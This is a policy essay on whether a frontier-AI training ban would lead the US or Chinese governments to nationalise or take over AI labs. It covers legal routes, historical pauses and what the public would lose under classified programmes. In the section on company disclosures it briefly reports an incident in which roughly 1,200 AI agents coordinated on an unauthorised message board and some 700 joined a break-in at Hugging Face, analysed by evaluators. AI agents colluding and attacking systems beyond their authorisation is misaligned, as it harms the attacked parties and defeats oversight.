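China's government could probably seize an AI company more easily than any Western government could, but it has less need to. It can already influence private developers through security reviews, compulsory model registration, state purchasing, the allocation of computing power and direct instructions from officials. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". State-owned companies build large computing centres and draw private developers into national projects, but the developers remain formally independent.

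The Chinese state also takes small stakes in companies to gain control over them. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a seat on its board. As with U.S. Steel, the special rights attached to the stake mattered far more than its size.

Beijing has good reasons to stop there. China's best developers depend on elite engineers, open research and paying customers. A nationalised laboratory might lose all three, and its managers might come to focus on pleasing officials. A 2025 law reaffirmed that private companies are an important part of the economy. According to the Cairo Review, China would consider harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious incident, if there were a threat of war over Taiwan, or if American laboratories crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, it would probably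 begin with tighter licensing and more party officials inside the company.

According to the journal, there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry. But in 2025 a senior American official told reporters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. Outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute, because a company that follows informal instructions leaves no contract as evidence. For the same reason, a Chinese law that banned only private training would do little to reassure other countries. Officials could move the work to a state-owned partner and keep the same engineers.

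Chinese analysts have similar doubts about the United States. They take the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that the US government will not let a company's principles override national security. Each government can therefore treat the other's soft nationalisation as a reason to increase control over its own AI companies.

### Forecasts and proposals

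In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of a US government takeover of frontier AI. His essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted some kind of government project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could protect its weights from Chinese spies, and that a government chain of command should control such a powerful technology, rather than a company's chief executive. He compared the project to the Manhattan Project but did not think the government would necessarily own the laboratories, which might instead work for it much as Lockheed Martin does. His deadline has not passed, but at the end of 2026 private companies still build the leading American models, and the president says he will not nationalise those companies.

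Two months later Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued that the comparison was misleading. The atomic bomb began as a government project, whereas AI already had more than $1 trillion of private money behind it, tens of thousands of people working on it and customers throughout the economy. The parent companies of several laboratories were worth more than $1 trillion each. Cheng and Katzke expected soft nationalisation, in which the government would add controls as its security worries grew, and they listed 13 groups of measures it might use, from monitoring to shareholdings. They thought full ownership would be a last resort, because officials could get the control they wanted without it.

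Events since then fit their forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. But the obstacles they cite are mostly those of an ordinary industry in ordinary times. A government convinced that a company was about to build something able to overthrow it would find the money and pass the law to nationalise it. It might also impose so many soft controls that the arrangement differed from ownership mainly in who received the dividends.

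#### Public agencies

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, want public ownership for a different reason. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), they argue that the two companies may never make a lasting profit because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, and competitors give away nearly equivalent ones. If investors abandon the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn them into public agencies that develop AI for everyone.

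One proposal would split each AI company in two. A body like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, would develop the models, and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities. Public managers could also avoid the duplicate training runs of rival companies and limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. The power to limit training would amount to a standing pause that needs no inspectors to catch companies cheating, but it would work only as long as the managers wanted restraint.

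The proposal depends on a crash in the companies' value. Schneier and Sanders do not ask the government to buy them while investors value them at trillions of dollars, which would be extremely expensive. They also do not discuss the armed forces. A bankrupt laboratory with a model able to break into computer networks would interest the Pentagon at least as much as the civilian agencies that provide public services, so Congress would have to write civilian control and openness into the law from the start.

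#### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States build frontier AI with its allies and the main companies, including Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and the leading developers. The partners would start with a pilot project, increase the investment if it went well, and eventually merge the remaining frontier projects into it. Belfield ranks this joint project, a private project and a purely national one from best to worst on each of seven qualities.

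| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

He expects the joint project to be more legitimate and harder to misuse because several democracies would have to approve its decisions. A national project could impose the strictest security, but rival states would have more reason to fear it. Companies score worst on safety because competition rewards speed, and best on feasibility because they already exist.

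The scholar makes clear that these ranks are his own judgements. Adding them up would be a mistake because it would treat feasibility as just one of seven qualities, when an allied project that never starts provides no legitimacy or safety. His plan also dates from 2024, before the June 2026 export order cut off allies' access to Mythos within days. European governments might now want firmer guarantees before paying for computing centres on American soil.

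#### The case against state control

Thierer rejects both hard and soft nationalisation. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that officials who own part of the industry would start choosing winners, leaving companies to compete for political favour. He cites Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board in the late 1970s and concluded that it protected airlines from competition so thoroughly that Congress should abolish it. Thierer also fears for free speech. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage, and a government with a stake in AI companies could put similar pressure on them over their models' output.

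The objection about speech is hard to dismiss, because the abuse it describes requires only an official with a grudge and some leverage, and a federal court found in August that Anthropic had faced both. The argument about competition is weaker for frontier training. Competition is useful because many companies try many things, but very few can afford the largest training runs, and supporters of a pause want fewer people to try the most dangerous things. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, and a mandated pause could be such a rule if it also bound the state.

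David Sacks makes the political version of this case, warning in a statement quoted by the R Street Institute that "Nationalization of AI will accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward." He told fellow conservatives who favour AI regulation to worry about a "Central Government AI" with even greater power over information and behaviour. His warning also applies to AI companies, which he has accused of using fear to win favourable rules. If they persuade Washington that their product is as dangerous as a weapon, Washington may decide to take control of it. The Cairo Review makes the same point about Amodei, who describes AI both as a possible catastrophe and as something democracies must master first. But a company that believed its product was dangerous could hardly avoid the risk of nationalisation by keeping quiet, and officials can read test results themselves.

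### How a takeover would work in law

The simplest way for the US government to acquire an AI company is to buy it. Congress would have to fund the purchase and the owners would have to agree to sell. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus set out a path to a value above $2 trillion. At that value, Anthropic and OpenAI, which is valued at $1.4 trillion, would together cost at least $3.4 trillion, nearly half of annual federal spending. Even a majority of OpenAI's shares might not give the government control, because a non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors.

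#### Taking property and paying for it

If the owners refuse to sell, the government can use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation", normally the property's market value on the day of the taking. The power covers more than land. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and a model's weights are probably among the most valuable trade secrets a company can own.

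Officials also need a statute that authorises the taking. An act of 1931 provides a quick procedure for taking land, including the land under a data centre. The government files a declaration, deposits its own estimate of the price and gets ownership at once, while a court works out the final sum. No equivalent exists for a whole AI company, so Congress would have to write one.

The government could also take control for a limited time and pay rent. When it ran the railways during the First World War, Congress guaranteed the owners their average operating income over the previous three years. Under that formula, a loss-making AI company would receive nothing, and its owners would sue for more, with two Supreme Court rulings to support them. In 1949 the Court ruled that the army, which had taken over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, owed the laundry's owners for the customers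 they lost as well as for the building. In 1951 it made the government cover a coal company's losses from a period of federal control.

Compensation is especially hard to settle when nationalisation follows a training ban. Suppose a company is worth $1.4 trillion and a ban halves its value. A government that bought it the next month would pay $700 billion less because of its own order. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that officials may not benefit from a fall in price caused by the prospect of the taking itself. The owners would argue that the ban was the first step of the takeover, and the government would argue that it was a separate safety measure. The government's argument would be stronger if Congress had passed the pause long before the purchase and applied it to everyone, while a purchase within weeks of the pause would support the owners.

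#### Contracts

Directed contracts are much cheaper. The government pays a company to do certain work under an agreement that requires secure buildings, cleared staff, rights to the weights and priority for military users. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceXAI's predecessor). These sums are small for companies of this size, so they can afford to refuse, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The government then has to resort to threats, such as exclusion from military purchasing or an order under the Defense Production Act. During a training ban, companies would have more reason to accept, because an exempt contract would be their only legal way to keep training.

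#### The steel seizure case

A president who wanted to act quickly might try to take control of companies without going through Congress. President Truman did this on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, when a strike threatened the supply of steel for weapons. He told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, and Sawyer instructed the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

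Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and neither supported Truman's action. Courts now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, in a "zone of twilight" when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a power of seizure and declined.

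Congress has so far neither authorised nor refused to authorise the seizure of AI companies. If S. 2938 became law and Congress then rejected a recommendation to nationalise, a president who did so anyway would be in a position much closer to Truman's, who seized the steel mills in 1952 after Congress had declined to authorise such seizures. The Supreme Court's ruling against Truman does not restrict Congress itself, which could authorise a takeover if it compensated the owners. The ruling also doesn't help a company that agrees to cooperate, because a court can block a seizure only if someone sues.

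The government held the steel mills for eight weeks before it lost in court, but the seizure did little lasting harm because it could give the mills back. If the government seized an AI laboratory, officials could copy the weights in minutes, and a judge who ordered them to delete every copy would have no reliable way of checking that they had. The company would therefore have to win an emergency order within hours of the seizure for a court victory to be of much use.

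### Staff and data centres

A government that overcame the legal problems could still lose the company's employees. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and California, where most of the AI laboratories are, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service, where most salaries are capped a little below $200,000, and let dissatisfied researchers leave. Their other model, the national laboratory, would lose fewer people, because contractors employ nearly all the staff and do not have to follow the civil-service pay scale.

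Secrecy would drive out more staff than low pay alone. Security clearances normally go only to American citizens and often take months, while the laboratories employ many foreign researchers. A civilian agency doing mostly open work could keep foreign researchers whom a classified programme would lose. A domestic ban would leave staff with fewer other employers, but they could still move abroad or leave the field. The state might also need fewer staff than it once would have, since models now write most of a leading laboratory's code.

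Anthropic and OpenAI train largely in data centres that belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. A government that nationalised either laboratory could keep renting this capacity, or it could also take over the data centres and compensate their owners, but many of these companies' data centres also serve banks, hospitals and government departments. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may come to act almost as regulators, citing public reports that Amazon alerted officials to a possible weakness in Fable 5.

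The US government's own computers cannot yet replace those of AI companies. El Capitan, the Energy Department's supercomputer for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,500 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, it would need more than two years to perform the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP that training Mythos 5 probably took. OpenAI had nearly 40 times as much computing power as El Capitan at the end of 2025.

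Google presents the opposite difficulty, because it owns its data centres, designs many of its chips and uses its models in search, email and advertising. A government that wanted only the frontier laboratory would have to separate it from a company whose products billions of people use every day. It would be much easier to leave Google intact and give it a contract.

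## Whether a ban would move the work into state programmes

Critics of a pause have long expected banned research to continue elsewhere. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, predicted that it would go underground or move to countries with looser rules. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks it could end up with governments. In *Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast debate with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, he argued that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it. Under a ban, he argued, only a "specially sanctioned group" could do that research, and it would have a monopoly, perhaps as a global cartel of governments.

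Tegmark would avoid the monopoly by licensing AI much as regulators license medicines. Any company could go ahead with a powerful system once it had convinced independent experts that the benefits outweighed the harms. But he also says most scientists in the field have no idea how to control something vastly smarter than people. If so, no company could pass his test for now, and someone would still have to decide who may do the research that might eventually let one pass.

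### From a ban on companies to a state programme

Suppose Congress stops companies from training models above 10^25 FLOP for two years and exempts the government. That exemption alone would change little. Federal agencies are already allowed to train frontier models, but there is no public sign that any of them has. Companies employ most of the people and own most of the chips that agencies would need, so an exemption for contractors would matter more. Congress would have to add one if it used wording like Sanders and Casar's "person or entity".

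The ban would also put researchers out of work and leave training clusters idle. The Pentagon could already afford to rent the clusters. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, the computing for one run the size of Mythos 5's would cost about $2.3 billion, less than the navy pays for a new attack submarine. Experiments and salaries might multiply that several times. But the armed forces lack people who know how to train frontier models, and that is probably what has kept them out of the field, rather than money. A ban would make those people easier to hire.

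A ban might free fewer chips than the size of the clusters suggests, because inference would stay legal and companies could switch many of the chips to serving customers. Barnett points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Similarly, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to warn Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

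Barnett's objection is strongest against a programme that moves people to a remote laboratory. Under a government contract, engineers could stay at their current desks and train a model for the state. The leading AI companies also publish much less about their methods than physicists did in the 1930s, so a rival would learn less if they stopped publishing. And a government that didn't need to keep its programme secret could advertise the jobs.

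Officials might also fear that a rival was training in secret. A pause makes this worse in one respect, since a country that cheats gains more when everyone else has stopped training. An intelligence agency that could not rule out a secret Chinese programme would have an argument for starting an American one as insurance. But this fear already pushes governments towards AI without a ban, and the danger comes mainly from a pause that nobody can check, since inspections by both countries would reduce the fear.

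Finally, a ban might persuade officials that AI is valuable, since governments seldom ban useless technologies. American officials need little persuading. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) notes that the June executive order on early access to new models also told agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for deciding which models count as frontier models. A ban might have more effect on governments that have shown less interest in AI.

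### Whether an alarmed government would want to

A government that bans frontier training because it fears the technology may also be unwilling to do the training itself, depending on what it fears. If officials were worried about criminals or careless companies, they could easily conclude that AI was safe in their own hands. If they thought that nobody could control a sufficiently capable model, public ownership would not help, because a model could escape from a government laboratory as well as from a private one. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own country's AI would probably also be willing to enforce an international agreement. The same worry ought to make them hold back state laboratories.

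But governments rarely have a single opinion. In 1954 President Eisenhower was drawn to a moratorium on nuclear tests, partly to improve America's image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council. Lewis Strauss, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to continue testing to keep the United States ahead of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower was reluctant to oppose the commission, according to the National Security Archive, and the question stayed deadlocked for years.

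Something similar could happen with AI. Congress might pass a pause because it feared losing control of the technology, while the Pentagon remained confident that it could manage the risk. A president who agreed with Congress might still hesitate to overrule the generals. Political leaders who fear the technology are unlikely to start a crash programme, but their fear would not necessarily stop an agency from continuing work it had already begun.

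Ball's point about safety research, that alarm can also be a reason to train models, applies to governments with good intentions. Officials who wanted to know when they could lift the pause might decide that they needed a dangerous model to study and that only the state should have one.

### Programmes that come before bans

A state programme and a ban on private training could also occur together without the ban causing the programme. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a US government project that uses so much computing power that it creates "a de-facto ban" on frontier training elsewhere, even though the companies remain private. Belfield describes a milder version, in which chipmakers sell their best chips first, or eventually only, to an allied project, and no law forbids anyone to train. He estimates that this would reduce the number of frontier projects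 from perhaps four to perhaps one. But he adds that if clusters and models come to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, very few organisations will be able to compete anyway.

A crisis could also lead a government to impose both a ban and a state takeover. In April 1917, because the United States had entered the First World War, the government ordered amateur radio stations off the air and the navy took over the commercial stations it wanted. After the war Congress declined to make the navy's control permanent, and the stations went back to their owners in 1920. A war scare over Taiwan might similarly lead a government to ban frontier AI training and take over AI labs, and it would be a mistake to blame the takeover on the ban.

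### Four historical pauses

The usual evidence that bans move work into state programmes comes from weapons and biology. Four cases are well documented, but they differ greatly in who had to stop and how others could check that they had.

| Case | Who had to stop | How others could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | The US, British and Soviet governments | Each country's own detectors; no agreed inspections | Lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing |
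| Biological Weapons Convention, signed 1972 | Governments that joined | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Scientists everywhere, by choice | No formal checks | Scientists largely complied, then resumed under safety rules |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | Researchers with US government money | Reviews of grants | Funding resumed under a new review process |

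#### Nuclear tests

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. The arrangement took another seven months to settle, and in the meantime the countries hurried to finish more tests. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) lists the pressures on the moratorium, including uncertainty about how to verify a ban and domestic demands to resume testing. The moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began testing again.

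The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 covered only explosions, so weapons laboratories could keep designing bombs. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever, at about 50 megatons.

American scientists also worked close to the limit of the testing moratorium. *Hydronuclear Experiments*, by Thorn and Westervelt, describes work at Los Alamos during the moratorium to find out whether certain weapons might explode by accident. Some of the experiments released a very small amount of nuclear energy. They revealed safety problems, and engineers could not make some of the design changes needed until full testing resumed. A government that had banned AI training could make the same kind of exception for small safety experiments, which might be useful, but outsiders would have trouble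 telling whether they were small.

McDonnell concludes that rival powers are more likely to keep a nuclear agreement when neither worries about the other gaining an advantage, leaders think long-term and cheating is hard to conceal. At the start of an AI pause, rivals would worry about each other's gains, and cheating would be hard to detect.

#### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a much more alarming case. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it was the largest and most sophisticated any nation has undertaken, and it was expanding massively just as Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like part of the civilian drug industry but reported to a secret directorate of the Defence Ministry. The treaty provided for no inspections,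 and the West learned little about Biopreparat until one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, so the treaty did not create it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the programme to a secret decree of 1928 and dates the decision to use genetic engineering to between 1969 and 1971. Because the work was about to become illegal, officials classified it even more tightly than nuclear weapons, and probably only a few people on the General Staff knew about it.

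Soviet suspicion of the United States also played a part. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and journalists watched the army destroy its stocks. Soviet officials who toured a former weapons laboratory in August 1972 complained that the visit was superficial, and the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks that Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the Soviet programme, probably claimed that Washington had transferred its research to companies and universities. If so, Smirnov was wrongly arguing that a ban had displaced state work into private hands.

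American intelligence may have added to that suspicion. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asks whether it was "a little too clever" in deceiving the Soviets. Governments that bluff about secret AI programmes could give their rivals a reason to start real ones.

The initiative in Moscow came partly from a scientist seeking funding. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. Former colleagues remembered him saying that party leaders would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and a co-author interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone to win political backing for the programme. AI researchers with no legal way to train a large model would have a similar reason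 to approach the Pentagon.

#### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 eleven American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. These included experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people, including scientists from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

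No evidence has emerged that a government took up the postponed experiments because university scientists had stopped. The Soviet military was pursuing genetic engineering, but its leaders had decided to do so about three years before Berg's letter.

The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research followed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new review system.

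In this case the government restricted its own funding and left privately funded laboratories free, whereas an AI ban aimed at companies would do the opposite. Displaced work would have gone to private sponsors or abroad. The best-known dispute concerns an American-funded project on bat coronaviruses that involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that the pause did not cover the project, and critics have since argued that it should have. But the grant began before the pause, so the dispute is over what counted as banned work, and there is no evidence that the ban moved the project to China.

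### Hidden work and displaced work

The Soviet programme shows that a state can promise to stop something and then do it secretly for two decades, but not that banning private work makes a state start its own programme. Showing that would require a government that had not been doing the work, a law that stopped private developers, and records showing that officials started a programme because of the law. None of the four cases fits, because governments restricted themselves in 1958 and 1972, scientists restricted themselves in 1974, and a government restricted its own grants in 2014.

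Earlier Soviet biology offers a closer example. Until 1964 Stalin and then Khrushchev backed the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and the state forbade biologists to teach or apply it. Zilinskas writes that some directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretences. One leading genetics institute later grew out of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, which had helped to build the Soviet bomb.

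Here a domestic ban did push research into an institution with military connections. But the Soviet state already owned the laboratories the geneticists had left, and they moved to escape the ban rather than to make weapons. The episode is better evidence that determined researchers will seek a powerful protector than that powerful institutions will recruit researchers whose work is banned.

The two biological pauses with no known displacement are also weak evidence. A successful secret programme would leave little trace, and the Soviet programme Biopreparat escaped public notice for more than 15 years. The recombinant DNA moratorium is the stronger evidence of the two, because half a century of defections, memoirs and released documents has exposed the Soviet programme but no programme that the moratorium caused. The 2014 pause is too recent to justify the same confidence.

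### What carries over to AI

AI's military value makes a ban more likely to move work into state programmes than the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA experiments was. The United States had just given up biological weapons, so its armed forces had little obvious use for the postponed experiments, whereas American intelligence already uses a frontier model in its cyber work. The likelihood still depends on how officials judge the military value, and those judgements can differ. Soviet generals expanded their biological programme although American officials had judged such weapons to have little military use.

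Frontier training takes thousands of chips and a large skilled staff, whereas a few biologists could carry out a recombinant DNA experiment in an ordinary laboratory. These requirements rule out most underground projects, so foreign companies and governments are the most likely places for banned work to continue. Over time, better algorithms will make the work possible in more places.

Data centres are easier to find than the laboratories of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, but a secret training run inside one is harder to detect than a nuclear test. Seismographs can pick up a large test from thousands of kilometres away, whereas a satellite photograph of a data centre won't show whether its chips are being used to train a model or answer users' questions. A state that used a company's existing site would not have to build anything new. Inspectors entered military bases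 under the START treaties, but no comparable agreement exists for AI.

The largest difference is that the American government depends on private firms. The Soviet state owned Biopreparat's laboratories, and Communist Party committees controlled senior scientific appointments. Washington would need the cooperation of companies whose staff can resign and talk to journalists. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. A programme can therefore continue even if staff at one company refuse to take part.

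A training ban would also make it harder for companies to refuse government contracts, since only those with exempt contracts could keep training. A company that turned one down would lose its best researchers to a competitor that had accepted. This is the clearest way the ban itself could move work into state programmes, because it changes what companies will agree to even if the government's aims stay the same. Congress could largely prevent this by refusing to exempt contractors.

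The government would then have to rely on its own staff and machines, which takes time. The Manhattan Project needed about three years from the army's takeover to the first test. Even if the Energy Department waited a year for methods three times as efficient, its El Capitan supercomputer would need about nine months to train a model like Mythos 5. A six-month pause that covered contractors would end before such a programme had produced much. During a pause of several years, the government could catch up with the companies, because they would have stopped training new models.

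## What the public would no longer see

If frontier AI work moved into government, how much information the public lost would depend on what it can see now and which part of government took over. Outsiders can learn a fair amount about the leading private companies, and state laws have begun to require companies to disclose some of this information. A classified programme would end nearly all of this access, but a civilian agency could be more open than any company.

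### What outsiders learn about private companies

The public can learn a lot about an incident when a company cooperates, as it did after the July break-in at Hugging Face. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on why its safeguards had failed. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that assess AI risks, published their own analysis the same day, at OpenAI's invitation. They used about 1,300 transcripts to work out that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a non-profit group's lawsuit for government records, gives these details and contrasts the two reports with official secrecy about AI testing.

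Companies also usually publish a system card for each new model, describing its abilities, known faults and safety test results. The company chooses what to include, but anyone with an account can check some of the claims by testing the released model. If the weights are public, researchers can study the model on their own machines.

California was the first state to require some disclosure. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties for developers: publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York also requires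 large developers to summarise their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028.

Some of this information goes only to officials. According to the California Legislature, developers submit confidential summaries of the risks from using models internally, and the law exempts certain reports from public-records requests. Companies can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security.

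Evaluators who work inside the companies see more than the laws require companies to disclose. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other evaluators that let them publish independently but allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and ask for delays. Such evaluators can study models that the public has never used, but only while the company gives them access.

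Other information comes from people with their own reasons to disclose it. More than a thousand employees signed the July statement on pacing AI development. The judgment in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon made the details of a contract dispute public. Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors about serious risks to their business, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both reportedly preparing to sell shares.

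### What would happen to each source of information

The table gives the likely results in the United States if the federal government took over frontier training.

| Source today | Classified programme | Civilian public agency | Soft nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Secret, if anyone writes them | Public if Congress requires it | Public for commercial models |
| Incident reports under state law | None | None, unless Congress creates a federal duty | Continue for commercial work |
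| Embedded evaluators | Need clearances and write secret reports | Can publish | Probably excluded from secret projects |
| Staff letters and whistleblowers | Official channels only | Legal protection for most disclosures | Depends on the project |
| Lawsuits | Often blocked | Mostly possible | Blocked if they would expose secret work |
| Information for investors | None | A public budget instead | Continues, with little on secret contracts |
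| Tests of released models | No released model | Possible, especially with open weights | Commercial models only |

If the models that broke into Hugging Face had belonged to a classified programme, the company's security team would still have noticed the attack but might never have learned who was responsible. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA). Within weeks North Korean hackers had used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across England. The NSA has never published an account of how it lost the tools.

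A civilian agency could publish more than companies do now. The Swiss model Apertus is already more open than any leading American company's best models. But the agency's openness would depend on the law that created it. States generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations, so a federal agency in California would not have to follow SB 53. Congress would need to impose equivalent duties or rely on the agency to volunteer the information.

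Under soft nationalisation, the public would still see a company's commercial products and might wrongly assume that they were all it made. Defence contractors already keep some of their work secret. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin told investors that it had lost another $950 million on a classified aeronautics programme, without saying what it was building. A president can also exempt companies that help with national-security work from some rules on keeping accurate accounts.

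### How governments keep work secret

American officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much damage its release could do. Under the current executive order, they can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A company's own research therefore normally can't be classified, but work it does under a government contract can be. This is one reason soft nationalisation could hide a project without changing who owns it.

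Congress would probably have to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act before the government could classify research that a company did for itself. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts seldom allow. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Officials could therefore find it easier to restrict access to a finished model's weights than to stop researchers from discussing how to build one.

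To see classified information, a person needs both a security clearance and a reason connected to their job. Special access programmes add further limits, such as a list of named people who may know about the project. The Pentagon normally reports these programmes to the congressional defence committees each year. For the most sensitive ones, the defence secretary can waive the report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. If a secret AI project were handled this way, those few legislators would have to oversee it without help from most of their colleagues or any outside expert.

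Employees with clearances sign lifelong agreements to keep classified information secret. They can report wrongdoing to an inspector general or, by an approved route, to the intelligence committees. If they give classified information to a journalist instead, they risk up to ten years in prison for each offence under the Espionage Act. A federal employee who exposes wrongdoing without revealing classified information usually has legal protection, unless a statute forbids the disclosure.

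Anyone can ask a federal agency for records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can withhold classified material, confidential business information and many internal discussions. Requests can also take months. Adam Marshall notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that the backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. At that speed, a record about a frontier model might arrive after a newer model had replaced it.

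A lawsuit can force the government to produce documents, unless it successfully claims the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court recognised this privilege in 1953 in *United States v. Reynolds*, a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an air force bomber. The air force refused to hand over its accident report, saying the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Court accepted this without reading the report. A daughter of one of the victims found the declassified report in 2000. It contained evidence of poor maintenance but did not describe the secret equipment. An appeals court still declined to reopen the case, because details of the bomber might have been sensitive at the time. People harmed by a secret AI system could lose in the same way even if their complaint was justified.

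The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever runs them. A European company that supplied a system only to an army would be exempt from the Act's duties for that system, but not for a product it also sold to the public. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to the intelligence agencies or require other departments to release information that came from the agencies.

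In China, where courts and journalists can do little to challenge official secrecy, outsiders would mainly lose access to the models. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so foreign researchers can test the models without permission. If the government ran a classified programme, it would have strong reasons to keep the weights secret.

### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak, yet most members of Congress voted to fund it without knowing that it existed. At first the army hid the money under broad headings in its budget. In June 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime spending began asking about the plutonium plant at Hanford. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to drop the inquiry, and he did.

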